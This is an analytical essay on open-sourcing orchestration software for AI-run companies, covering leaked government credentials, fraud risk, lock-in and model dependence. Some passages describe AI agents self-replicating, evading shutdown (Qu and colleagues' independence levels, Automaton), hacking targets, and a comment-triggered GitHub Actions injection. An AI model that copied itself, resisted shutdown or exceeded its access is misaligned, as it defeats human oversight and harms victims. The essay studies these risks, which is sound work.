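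The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret because press coverage focuses on the worst examples and doesn't make clear what ControlPlane counted as a problem. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) highlights exposed secrets, such as passwords, and gaps in access control. About 230 codebases had some problem, so if only a little over 100 flaws were serious, many of those codebases presumably had only minor ones.

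The worst case involved the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England. Someone there had accidentally uploaded a credential for its Microsoft systems to GitHub and had not fully removed it. A repository normally keeps its earlier versions, so a password deleted from the current files can still be read in the history. This credential stayed readable for 18 months. It gave access to all the organisation's shared document sites and, according to Infobae, would have let its holder read and change employees' private files, including personnel records. Nesbitt-Smith said an attacker could have stolen everything or encrypted it for ransom.

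The Inspectorate said its monitoring had detected his activity in August and that it was already treating this as a security incident when ControlPlane contacted it. It fixed the problem within 20 minutes of the report and said it had confirmed that nobody had stolen data.

Supporters of closing code can point out that a private repository would have kept the credential out of public view. Outside readers are supposed to catch such mistakes, but apparently no well-meaning reader reported this one for 18 months. Anyone with an ordinary AI subscription could have found the credential before Nesbitt-Smith did.

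Supporters of open code can reply that an outsider found the credential only because the repository was public. Making the repository private would not have cancelled the credential, so anyone who had copied it could still have used it. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, blamed the Inspectorate's internal process, not open source. Nesbitt-Smith himself said the "worst-case scenario" was closing repositories without first fixing the flaws, because attackers probably have copies already and a sudden closure would draw attention to the weak spots.

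In another of his examples, a Scottish government open-data website sent an administrator's key to every visitor's browser as part of the page. Making the site's repository private would not have protected the key, since anyone could read it in the page's code. ControlPlane reported the exposure in June, and the government later shut the site down permanently.

The study had no comparison group of private repositories, so it can't show whether publication made these bodies more or less careless. *Analysis of GitHub Repositories Surfaces Nearly 23M Secrets* reports that GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords, found at least one readable secret in 35% of private repositories and 4.6% of public ones. Developers may well be less careful when they expect no outsiders to look. But public GitHub is full of homework and abandoned experiments that never needed a password, which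 would lower the public figure. Fewer people can read a secret in a private repository, at least until someone breaks in or the repository becomes public.

### The government's own search

The UK government had already run a similar search of its own code, with much better access to the people who could fix it. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study from its Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine organisations used advanced AI models to search public government code. They recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models, about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. Muncaster (2026) reported the results on 15 June in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*.

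The teams chose their own methods. One passed each repository through six AI stages, each challenging the conclusions of the one before, and then had a person check every line of the result. Another ran conventional scanners first, then asked a model whether several small faults could combine into an attack. The Centre concluded that how a team organised the work mattered more than which model it used. People still struggled to check findings as fast as the models produced them.

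Some findings were already known and under control. The government says the teams repaired every critical flaw and found no sign that attackers had used any of them. The project later grew. By December, *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* (CNA, 2026) reported results from 18 departments and £24 million of further funding. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) cites parliamentary documents for a total of 1,352 flaws in 548 repositories.

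Publication made the June search easier to arrange. The code had already passed checks before release, so departments could give it to the AI companies with little further review. But the most striking flaw in the case study is an argument for the other side. It involved GitHub Actions, a service that automatically runs a project's routine jobs, such as testing or installing new code:

1. An outsider posted a specially written comment on a proposed change to the code.
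2. The comment started an automatic job. GitHub's usual safeguards against strangers didn't apply, because they cover jobs started by a stranger's proposed code, not by a comment.
3. The job copied text from the comment into a command and ran it.
4. The outsider's command could then read the access tokens available to the job, and might use them to approve changes or take over the repository.

Making that repository private would have blocked this attack immediately, since strangers can't comment on a private repository. Publishing code on a site like GitHub lets people send things to the project as well as read its code, and NHS England's critics paid little attention to this. But the team could also have removed the danger by switching off one automatic job and leaving the code public.

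### Was NHS England right?

A blanket closure was probably a mistake. It couldn't recall the copies that Eden and others had made, repair a running service or cancel a leaked password. NHS England also lost the chance for someone like Nesbitt-Smith to inspect its repositories and report what he found.

Keeping code private doesn't protect the shared software it runs on either. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's technology found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue* reports that 32 UK government services went offline, largely as a precaution during repairs. An attacker could exploit the flaw without seeing any of the government's own code.

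NHS England could have made a better case for a short, selective closure. It could have hidden only the repositories behind live services that hold patients' data, searched them with AI for a month, fixed the flaws it found and then reopened them. Old copies would still have circulated, but the closure would have slightly hindered casual attackers and kept new code hidden until someone had checked it. The government's own search shows that nine organisations could do much of this work in a month at a modest cost.

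Kimmich and John argue that a decision to close code because of one advanced model is soon out of date. They cite a July analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four months earlier. This doesn't quite support their conclusion, because hiding code that still has flaws becomes more attractive if attackers will soon have equally good tools. The analysis is better evidence that a pause gives defenders only a few months to make repairs. NHS England was still withdrawing code after more than six months.

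### If the code runs agents

An orchestration layer is a more tempting target than a scheduling tool or a page of health statistics, because it holds credentials for many services and can run commands. SecurityBrief Asia reports that GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files. Someone could easily repeat the Planning Inspectorate's mistake by sharing an exported Paperclip company on GitHub with a password in it, even if Paperclip's own code were secret. It would be safer to give each agent a separate credential that expires soon and works only for its own job.

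The GitHub Actions flaw is an even closer parallel. An AI-run company takes in text from strangers, such as customers' emails and complaints, and passes it to agents that can act on it. A government department can block strangers' comments on its code, but a shop has to accept messages from its customers. Its software therefore has to keep the text of those messages out of commands, and the agents that read them should hold as few credentials as possible. Closing the orchestration code does neither of these things.

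If Paperclip Labs closed its code, its self-hosting users would be in much the same position as Cal.com's. Both they and attackers could keep the existing version. The company would have a better argument for privacy when it launches its planned hosting service. It could still publish the rules for approvals and budgets while keeping the sensitive details listed by GDS out of the public code.

GDS's requirement for a named owner would be the hardest for an AI-run organisation to meet. The Planning Inspectorate was able to cancel its credential 20 minutes after the report because somebody with the authority to cancel it was paying attention. A company without staff could let an agent read security reports and cancel credentials, but then a stranger could shut down the business by sending a convincing false report. Somebody would have to be available at any hour to tell real reports from false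 ones.

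## Does open code make harmful or unaccountable organisations easier to run?

A named owner who answers security reports is useful only if the owner wants the company to behave well, and some won't. One might set thirty agents to sending false invoices, and another might start an agent business, lose interest and leave it trading. In such cases the person running the software causes the harm, or nobody can find out who that person is. Attacks on honest users are a different problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reported almost 400 malicious OpenClaw add-ons that targeted the people running the software.

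### What regulators assume

Benedict illustrates the problem with an imaginary trading company. By noon on its first day, its agents own large stakes in a dozen firms and are illegally using inside knowledge to trade ahead of other investors. The owners are anonymous, so the authorities have nobody to charge. He argues that most regulation assumes that officials can identify the person or company that made a decision and hold them to account, and that enforcement takes place within a defined jurisdiction.

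When people can copy a company, it is harder to establish who is responsible for what it does. Suppose someone anonymously publishes a Paperclip company that collects debts, with instructions telling its agents to threaten people, and 200 strangers import it. The author wrote the instructions but never contacted a debtor. Each importer started a copy, perhaps without reading the instructions. A regulator investigating a threat to a particular debtor would have to consider at least the author and the importer, and may not know either one's name.

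If the regulator does find an importer, it can fine that person and close that copy, but the other 199 keep running. Benedict (2025), in *Humans at the Helm*, warns that there may be "no board to be held to account". Paperclip does have a board, but it is just the user, who may have no money to pay a fine. Benedict's article, published on the consultancy PwC's website, ends by promoting PwC's system for managing agents, so PwC has an interest in making unmanaged agents sound alarming.

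The importer, the server, the model's provider and the debtors could fall under the jurisdiction of four different countries. If one host closes the server, the operator can restart from a backup with another host the same day.

Ordinary fraudsters already cause much of this trouble through shell companies and call centres abroad. Benedict's trading company also escapes mainly because its owners are anonymous, which would be as much of a problem if its software were secret. Courts have sometimes coped with organisations that claimed to have nobody in charge. In 2021 the founders of bZeroX, an American business offering trades in digital currencies, handed control to a DAO and suggested that this would put it beyond regulators' reach. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined them $250,000 the next year. It served its lawsuit against the DAO through the help chat on the DAO's website,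 and in 2023 a judge ordered the DAO to pay about $644,000 and shut the site down. The founders' names were public, which made the case easier than one that starts with an anonymous upload.

Benedict wants AI-run organisations that hold assets or trade to keep publicly auditable records. Records of payments alone might not identify anyone. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of AI agents that invest digital currency, concludes that the public ledger shows what an agent did but not who or what initiated it. Most of the supposed agents did not trade autonomously. Benedict also proposes a kill switch that would let regulators stop a dangerous organisation, but if the switch is part of open code, the operator can delete it.

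### What a fork can leave out

Paperclip's MIT licence doesn't restrict what people use the software for. Anyone may run or publish a fork without an approval step, budget limit or log, and they don't have to tell Paperclip Labs. Hire approval is a setting, so turning it off doesn't require a fork. Removing the budget stop or the log requires editing the code, which a coding agent could probably do in minutes.

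Automaton, an open-source agent from Conway Research, is supposed to earn enough to cover its running costs. AI Explorer's *Automaton* describes three "immutable" rules that require the agent to avoid harm, create value and be transparent. A person who copies the code can delete these rules before starting the agent, even if the agent itself cannot change them.

A developer who regrets releasing code can't recall it. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that hides where money came from, because North Korean hackers had used it. GitHub took down the code, but a professor at Johns Hopkins University soon republished it for teaching and research. The service itself kept running because nobody could change its core contracts. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't block those contracts, because nobody could own them.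 The developers could still be prosecuted, and in August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

A Paperclip company is easier to stop than Tornado Cash because it runs on a server that somebody can switch off. The Paperclip code will stay available after the company closes.

The law could also treat developers differently according to what they release. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest letting authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds while keeping people liable if they materially enable or benefit from its deployment, especially when required safeguards are missing. Under such a rule, someone who advertised a fork as having no approvals would presumably face more liability than Paperclip Labs. Ruan would go further and make agent enterprises legally identifiable, with traceable records,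 but the operators who cause this problem are the least likely to register. Qu and colleagues also note that some developers may release agents anonymously as experiments, so there may be no identifiable person to sue.

### Suspending a customer

The vendor of a hosted service can make the approval step mandatory, keep a log that customers can't edit, and suspend anyone who runs a fraud. Vendors of orchestration software don't seem to publish figures on how often they do this, but there is some evidence from the companies that provide the models. TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem* says that Google reportedly banned thousands of accounts in one sweep after people used OpenClaw in ways that overloaded one of its services. If so, providers can act on a large scale, although in this case Google was protecting its own capacity.

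OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. The following month, Anthropic described how a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic spent ten days investigating and banned accounts as it identified them, but by then the attackers had broken into a few of the targets. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports a case in which a person with little expertise did serious damage through hosted services. We can't say what share of harmful customers get suspended, because these cases were all detected and we don't know how many others went unnoticed.

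Suspending a user is also less effective if the same software is free to download. If Paperclip Labs bans a fraudster from its planned hosting service, he can install the open version on a rented server the same day.

### The marginal-risk test

That fraudster might have managed without Paperclip. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper about open-weight models, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. They say assessors should specify the threat, estimate the existing risk and the strength of existing defences, and then look for evidence of marginal risk. Assessors should also consider how easily new defences could counter that risk, and state their assumptions.

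Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to try the fraud in which thirty agents send false invoices. Without Paperclip, perhaps 600 would have a coding agent write something similar, 350 would use another open project and 50 would give up. Paperclip's marginal contribution is then 50 fraudsters rather than 1,000. But if every open project had stayed closed, as many as 400 people might have given up, so testing each project separately can understate how much they add together.

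How many people would give up depends on how hard the software is to rebuild. Qu and colleagues mention a 100,000-line C compiler that agents at Anthropic wrote with little human guidance in about two weeks, for roughly $20,000. Compilers suit agents well because they have a precise specification, plenty of existing tests and rival compilers to compare results with. But a fraudster's orchestration layer would be far smaller, with a task list, a timer and a count of what he has spent. He could leave out sign-in pages, approvals and the separation between different customers' companies, which are where many of Paperclip's serious faults were. Paperclip's own agents also write much of its code, so present models can evidently do this kind of work.

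A published orchestration layer probably saves a competent programmer days or weeks of work. It may matter more to people who can't program, since they would struggle to notice when a homemade version had gone wrong. Nobody seems to have measured this. Researchers could ask two groups of non-programmers to automate the same harmless business, give one group Paperclip and the other only a coding agent, and count how many in each succeed.

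The Chatham House essay in favour of open-source AI warns that closed development would concentrate control of a powerful technology in a few companies, and that safety can be a convenient argument for firms that want less competition. This concern is strong for models, which are very expensive to train, but weaker for orchestration layers, because if a fraudster can rebuild one cheaply, a small business can too.

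### The model and the layer

The choice of model probably affects what a harmful organisation can do more than the choice of orchestration layer does. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes five simulations by the start-up Emergence AI, each run by a different model. Claude was the safest, while the society run by xAI's Grok recorded 180 crimes and died out within four days. The result is suggestive, but one simulation per model isn't enough to separate the model's influence from luck. The simulations also didn't test how much the layer matters, which would require running the same model under several different layers. And a simulated society that collapses is quite unlike a business whose operator wants it to commit fraud.

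*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) has more direct evidence about harmful abilities. In its experiments, open-weight models running in open-source agent programs broke into simple targets and copied themselves there. So free software and a free model were enough for the easy cases, although frontier models succeeded substantially more often on the same targets. Real targets may be much better defended.

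The gap between open-weight and closed models is now fairly short. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at about four months for cyber abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average across a range of tests, down from about twelve months in its estimate a year earlier. A model that matches an older one on tests may still be less reliable over weeks of unsupervised work, so the practical gap for running a company could be longer.

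Open-weight models limit what a closed model's provider can achieve by refusing to serve an operator. If Anthropic and OpenAI both ban him, he can switch to an open-weight model and lose perhaps a few months of progress. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so he would probably rent access to one. That supplier could also refuse him, but there are many others, and some will do little to vet customers. Publishing a model's weights takes away its developer's power to refuse an operator, while publishing an orchestration layer does not.

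### Who can still say no

Qu and colleagues examine what it would take for an agent to escape every refusal. They define four levels of independence:

- At level 1, a person supplies the agent's accounts and computing power, and can stop it by shutting down the process or withdrawing its credentials.
- At level 2, the agent earns enough to pay its own way. In their notation, E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is the total cost of the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still depends on a particular host or an account tied to someone's identity, and closing either one stops it however much money it has.
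- At level 3, it can start copies of itself elsewhere. It survives if it creates working copies faster than others shut them down.
- At level 4, it can also change its own methods and code when platforms or markets change.

Suppose an agent starts three working copies of itself a week. It will spread if hosts shut down two a week, but eventually die out if they shut down four. An open orchestration layer does little to help the agent start copies faster, since it has to pay for each new server and for the model that runs on it.

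Qu and colleagues said that no fully self-sovereign agent existed as of April 2026. They still expect some to appear, because an agent can spread itself over several countries and pay in cryptocurrency. They write that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". Reducing prevalence would still help against everyday fraud, because halving the number of fraudulent companies would roughly halve the number of victims. It would offer less protection against a harm that a single agent could cause. Qu and colleagues compare self-sovereign agents to early botnets, networks of hijacked computers that did damage out of proportion to their number.

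### Agents released to support themselves

Several people have openly released agents meant to reach the higher levels, of which Automaton is the best known. Conway Research's *automaton* describes an agent that copies and improves itself with "No human operator required" and stops existing if it cannot pay. Its creator, Sigil Wen, said in February 2026 that thousands were already running and that some had used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). The number running is his own claim, and starting an agent is much easier than getting it to cover its costs. Wen argues that building autonomous AI in the open is safer than building it in private, while COAI Research's *Position* connects the project with a gradual loss of human control.

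Automaton is less independent than its description suggests. An article on the cryptocurrency exchange OKX's website says that Conway's closed-source server manages the keys to the AI models and the core of the payment system. If that is right, Conway could stop most of these agents by refusing to serve them, although someone could fork the code and replace those parts. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports a related objection from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, that the supposedly sovereign agents depend on models from highly centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He also thinks that lengthening the time before humans can correct what an AI does is bad for the world.

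Some agents have managed parts of the cycle. In February 2026 the developer Roland Bewick said that his OpenClaw agent had rented a server, bought AI credits with Bitcoin and set up a second agent without human help (Cryptoast, *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw*). But the first agent already had a funded wallet, and the second began marketing for the company that makes the wallet, so the announcement was partly an advertisement. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes servers that buy their own hosting and copy themselves. They worked in a replica of the Bitcoin network and the hosting market, so it is unclear whether real customers would pay them enough.

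Agents that handled real money mostly lost it. An agent called sami, which runs on an extended version of OpenClaw, started in March 2026 with $600 and instructions to live. sami openlife reports in *Week 1* that waking every five minutes to look for tasks used 85% of its budget in the first two days. After 79 days it had spent $2,370 and earned $50, according to samiopenlife in *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*. That post asks readers to buy a $5 magazine to keep the agent going, so it has a reason to make its finances look bad, but other accounts are similar. hlteoh37 describes an agent-run software venture that took in $3 in 61 days.

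Some of the little income agents earn comes from buyers' curiosity. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes buying an article from an agent on iLands, a hosted platform where agents sell work to cover their running costs and go dormant when the money runs out. He was paying for the novelty, and few agents can fund themselves that way.

The public payment records suggest that the wider agent economy is also small. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied x402, the payment system that Automaton uses. They counted 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, on the Base blockchain over 280 days. About 85% of the payments were circular or stayed within a linked group of accounts. Some of those may be a platform's legitimate bookkeeping, but they aren't evidence of outside customers. Only $187,861, or about $670 a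 day, demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name. As much as $20.3 million might have been genuine, so the size of the market is very uncertain. Even the genuine payments could have come from agents working for ordinary companies.

An agent that can't earn its running costs has to keep finding sponsors, and regulators can look for those sponsors. A fraudulent agent might cover its costs more easily, since stealing can be more profitable than legal business such as selling magazines. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent whose goal is revenue may discover this itself, even if its creator intended only legal work.

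### What evidence of harm would look like

A brief search found no documented case of someone using Paperclip or similar organisation-level software to run a fraud or another harmful business. The nearest reports are about single agents. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes one that reportedly also removed another person from the waiting list. OpenClaw is open source, but the reported hack took only one agent and didn't need an organisation chart or a budget.

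The lack of cases is only weak reassurance. Paperclip is less than a year old, and a victim who receives a false invoice can't tell what software scheduled the email. Police who seize a server may record the fraud but not the orchestration layer. Model providers are better placed to notice, since they receive each agent's instructions and might recognise Paperclip's standard wording.

Convincing evidence might be a seized server running a fork with its approval step removed, and messages showing that the operator could not have built the software himself. It could also be a provider's report that the same exported company, with the same job titles and fraudulent instructions, had appeared in hundreds of unrelated accounts. That harm would come from copying whole organisations, which would be harder for a criminal using homemade software. To show that publication made the difference, investigators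 would still need to check whether these groups formed faster, needed fewer skilled people or reached more victims for the same money than groups using closed or homemade software.

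## Does open code prevent lock-in?

If the software is open source and the company's setup fits in a folder, the owner can copy both to another supplier when the first one raises its prices. How much freedom this gives depends on what else the owner would have to redo or pay for after the move.

Economists call these expenses switching costs, and large ones lock a customer in. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that switching costs arise whenever a customer makes an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. His examples include closing a bank account and opening another, and learning to use a different computer program.

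An AI-run organisation that changes its orchestration software may face several of them:

- **Rewriting workflows.** The new software may assign tasks, ask for approval and wake agents differently.
- **Moving records and memory.** The company needs its tasks, documents and past approvals, along with any notes the agents saved for later use.
- **Retuning prompts.** If the new supplier uses another AI model, instructions that worked well with the old one may work badly.
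- **Retesting.** Somebody has to check that the agents still refuse the refunds they should refuse.
- **Lost work.** The company works more slowly during the change, or runs both systems for a while and pays twice.

### A $600,000 move

Suppose a company with thirty agents rents closed orchestration software, with an AI model included in the price. Moving to a rival that uses a different model would cost $600,000. The owner looks three years ahead, so moving makes sense only if it saves more than $600,000 in that time. Ignoring discounting (the lower value of money that arrives later), the most the supplier can charge above the rival's price is

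$600,000 / 3 years = $200,000 a year

Now suppose that the software is open source, the company's files are exportable and the rival runs the same code. Leaving costs $250,000, and the supplier's maximum premium falls to about $83,000 a year. The costs might break down like this, in invented figures:

| Cost of leaving | Closed software | Open code and exportable files |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting workflows | $200,000 | $20,000 |
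| Moving records and memory | $130,000 | $50,000 |
| Retuning prompts | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Retesting | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Lost work | $110,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $250,000 |

Open code removes most of the cost of rewriting workflows because the rival's software can already run them. Moving the records still costs money, since an export may leave out the history, as Paperclip's does. More than half of the $250,000 that leaving would still cost is for retuning and retesting, needed mainly because the model is changing. If the rival also offered the old model, retuning would cost nothing and retesting perhaps $20,000. Leaving would then cost $140,000, and the maximum premium would be about $47,000 a year.

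The premium can also last much longer than three years. An owner who repeats the three-year comparison every January will stay every time, and after ten years will have paid $2 million to avoid a $600,000 move.

These are maximum premiums, and discounts at the start may offset some of what customers pay later. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, in which suppliers charge low prices to win customers and high prices once those customers are locked in. In the simplest models, the early discount fully offsets the later premium, so a supplier that expected to collect an extra $600,000 would take $600,000 off at the start. Farrell and Klemperer think markets usually work less well than this, and that on balance switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them.

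Cabral, an economist at New York University, found that small switching costs can lower prices, so higher switching costs don't always mean higher prices. Klemperer acknowledged in 2005 that there was little convincing evidence from real markets. Cutting the cost of leaving from $600,000 to $250,000 therefore won't necessarily save the customer $117,000 a year, though it improves the customer's bargaining position.

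A supplier that negotiates with each customer separately can offer newcomers a bargain and charge old customers more. If it has to offer everyone the same price, overcharging old customers also drives away new ones. A public price list can therefore protect a customer somewhat, even when the code is closed.

### The case for owning the orchestration layer

*Open Source Is Not a Virtue*, an essay on the blog of the AI company Mozilla.ai, argues that users should own the software that coordinates their models, because it lasts longer than the models do. This software controls what context a model receives, which model gets which request and what happens when one fails. If a single vendor hosts all this, it can raise its prices, change direction or be sold, and the customer then has to migrate urgently. The essay accepts that users don't need to own everything, since durable systems can run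 on rented services such as Amazon's cloud.

Mozilla.ai benefits if readers agree, because it is building an open-source product of this kind, called Otari. But vendors do withdraw hosted tools. OpenAI launched Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing agents' workflows, in October 2025. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists Agent Builder's retirement date as 30 November 2026, less than fourteen months after its launch.

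Users who host the software themselves can keep running it after the company closes, but an abandoned copy soon needs repairs, and the right to repair the code only helps users who can do the work or pay someone else to do it. If Paperclip Labs had closed in March 2026, its users would have been left with software that strangers could take over, and would have had to find and fix the April flaws without the company's help.

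*Open Source Is Not a Virtue* concedes that most teams used to lack the time or expertise to change complicated infrastructure. It predicts that AI coding agents will solve this, because an owner can ask an agent to explain how retries work or to add a connection to a new model. This seems plausible for small, testable changes. Permission checks are riskier to change. Even Paperclip's maintainers missed a mistake in April when they fixed the same one in a nearby function. Every local change also makes it harder to install later updates from the original project. After two years of such changes, the owner may depend on the one programmer who remembers the reasons for them, or on the AI company whose model maintains the code.

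Coding agents also weaken the case for open code, because they can help customers leave closed products. If an agent could translate the company's workflows into a rival's format for $40,000, leaving the closed software in the example would cost $440,000 instead of $600,000. The advantage of open code would shrink from $350,000 to $190,000. The company would still need to export its workflows and records in a readable form, so a good export feature might matter more than a licence to the code.

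Hosting is probably the easiest layer to replace for a company that already runs the software itself. The orchestration server mostly stores records and starts other programs, and many cloud companies can host it. To switch, a customer of the vendor's hosting service first needs a full copy of the database, which an open-source licence doesn't oblige the vendor to hand over.

The connections to outside tools take more work to move. The agents may have access to an email account, a payment company, a supplier's ordering system and a dozen other services. An export should leave out the passwords and keys for all of them, so somebody has to authorise each connection again. If the old software supplier opened some of these accounts in its own name, the customer may not be able to take them. An AI-run shop should therefore hold its own account with the payment company, whatever software its agents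 use.

### When the model changes

An owner who keeps the same software and model provider still has to change models from time to time. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 for developers on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that requests for these models will return an error after that date. Versions that customers had fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) stop working on the same day. Some replacements don't accept the old "minimal" setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, so owners may have to change more in their code than the model's name.

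A replacement model may also cost more or less. Suppose a company's agents read 2 billion tokens a month and write 200 million. That would cost $900 a month with GPT-5 mini, $3,000 with GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends, and $300 with GPT-6 Luna. The company would have to test Luna on its own work to find out whether it is good enough.

Google planned to automatically redirect requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December. Agents built on the older models would keep running, but their answers and costs might change even if nobody at the company that uses them had touched the software.

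A company with its own copy of an open-weight model can run it indefinitely, so the developer can't force it to switch by retiring the model. But political pressure can still lead a company to drop one. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, relaying a CNBC report, says the coding company Cursor told two committees of the US Congress that it would explore dropping Chinese open-weight models. Cursor had built its own Composer 2 model on one of them, Kimi K2.5, and might have to replace the model to keep some of its customers.

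### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor also shows what can happen when a model supplier decides to leave. Its main product is an editor in which AI models help programmers write code, and its users liked being able to choose models from competing companies. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August.

Two weeks later, OpenAI said it intended to end the contract that supplied its models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and ruled out supplying new models before then. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI and xAI are also competitors, which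 may have made the decision easier.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). If that is right, having several suppliers protected Cursor's business fairly well. It helped programmers less if they had built a routine around one of OpenAI's models.

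Such a programmer had some ways around the cutoff. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that users could enter their own OpenAI key and pay OpenAI directly, which would work for chat and for agents inside the editor, but not for autocomplete, background agents or automations. Users could also install OpenAI's Codex extension, because Cursor is built on Microsoft's VS Code editor and accepts compatible extensions.

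If Cursor's own code had been open, users might have connected their keys to some of the missing features. But an open-source licence couldn't have made OpenAI accept their requests or supply Astra to a company it didn't trust.

OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement, days after SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said the deal included stronger protections for how people use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*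 (2026).

OpenAI hasn't explain​ed why it changed its mind. Clubic relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI. Whatever the reason, two large companies with things to offer each other settled the matter, whereas a lamp shop with thirty agents would have had little to bargain with.

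A self-hosted Paperclip company avoids one part of this problem because its owner usually has a direct account with the model's provider. A sale of Paperclip Labs therefore wouldn't give OpenAI a reason to cancel that account. If OpenAI cancelled it anyway, Paperclip's adapters would let the owner switch to another company's agent, though this would require retuning and retesting.

### What European law covers

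The European Union's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, includes rules meant to make it easier to leave a cloud provider. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), a customer can switch on two months' notice and move its data and other digital assets within 30 days, and from January 2027 the provider can't charge for the move. The Act allows up to seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible. It doesn't forbid penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so leaving may still be expensive.

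A hosted orchestration service would probably count as a cloud service under the Act, which defines the term broadly. Its customers could then demand their data in a format that other software can read. They couldn't demand the provider's trade secrets, and people may disagree about whether an agent's saved memory is customer data or a trade secret.

The ban on charges will save most AI-run companies little money, because their data is mostly text, which takes up little space. At nine cents a gigabyte, a typical list price for moving data out of a large cloud, a company with 5,000 gigabytes would save $450. The deadlines and the right to a usable export would help it much more, though neither reduces the work of retuning prompts.

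The Next Web points out two gaps that matter in a case like Cursor's. Nobody has ruled on whether the Act covers access to a model through an API, the interface that programs use to send requests to the model. The rules also protect a customer who wants to leave a provider, but not one whose provider ends the service. Cursor's users had 75 days' notice only because a contract between two other companies provided for it.

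### Open protocols

An open protocol is a published set of rules for how programs exchange data. It can make switching vendors easier even when the programs are closed. Without one, connecting ten agent programs to forty tools might take 400 connectors. If they all use the same protocol, they need fifty implementations, one for each program and each tool.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does this for connections between agents and tools. A payment company can publish one MCP server, a program that lists actions such as "issue refund" and the information each action needs. Any agent program that supports MCP can then use it. Agent2Agent (A2A) does something similar for connections between agents. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to sign in. Another agent can read the card, send that agent a task and receive progress reports and results, without seeing its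 memory or tools.

If the lamp shop changes its orchestration software, the payment company's MCP server should work with the new agents. The shop still has to give the agents permission to use the server and test them, since another model may interpret the description of "issue refund" differently and use the tool in cases the old model would have passed to a human. Neither protocol transfers the organisation chart, the budgets or the history of approvals. They reduce the cost of the connections, which is a modest part of the $600,000.

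The companies that created the protocols no longer own them. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. That foundation, which Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block, is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation in June. At the Agentic AI Foundation, a board drawn largely from member companies decides on budgets and new projects, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions.

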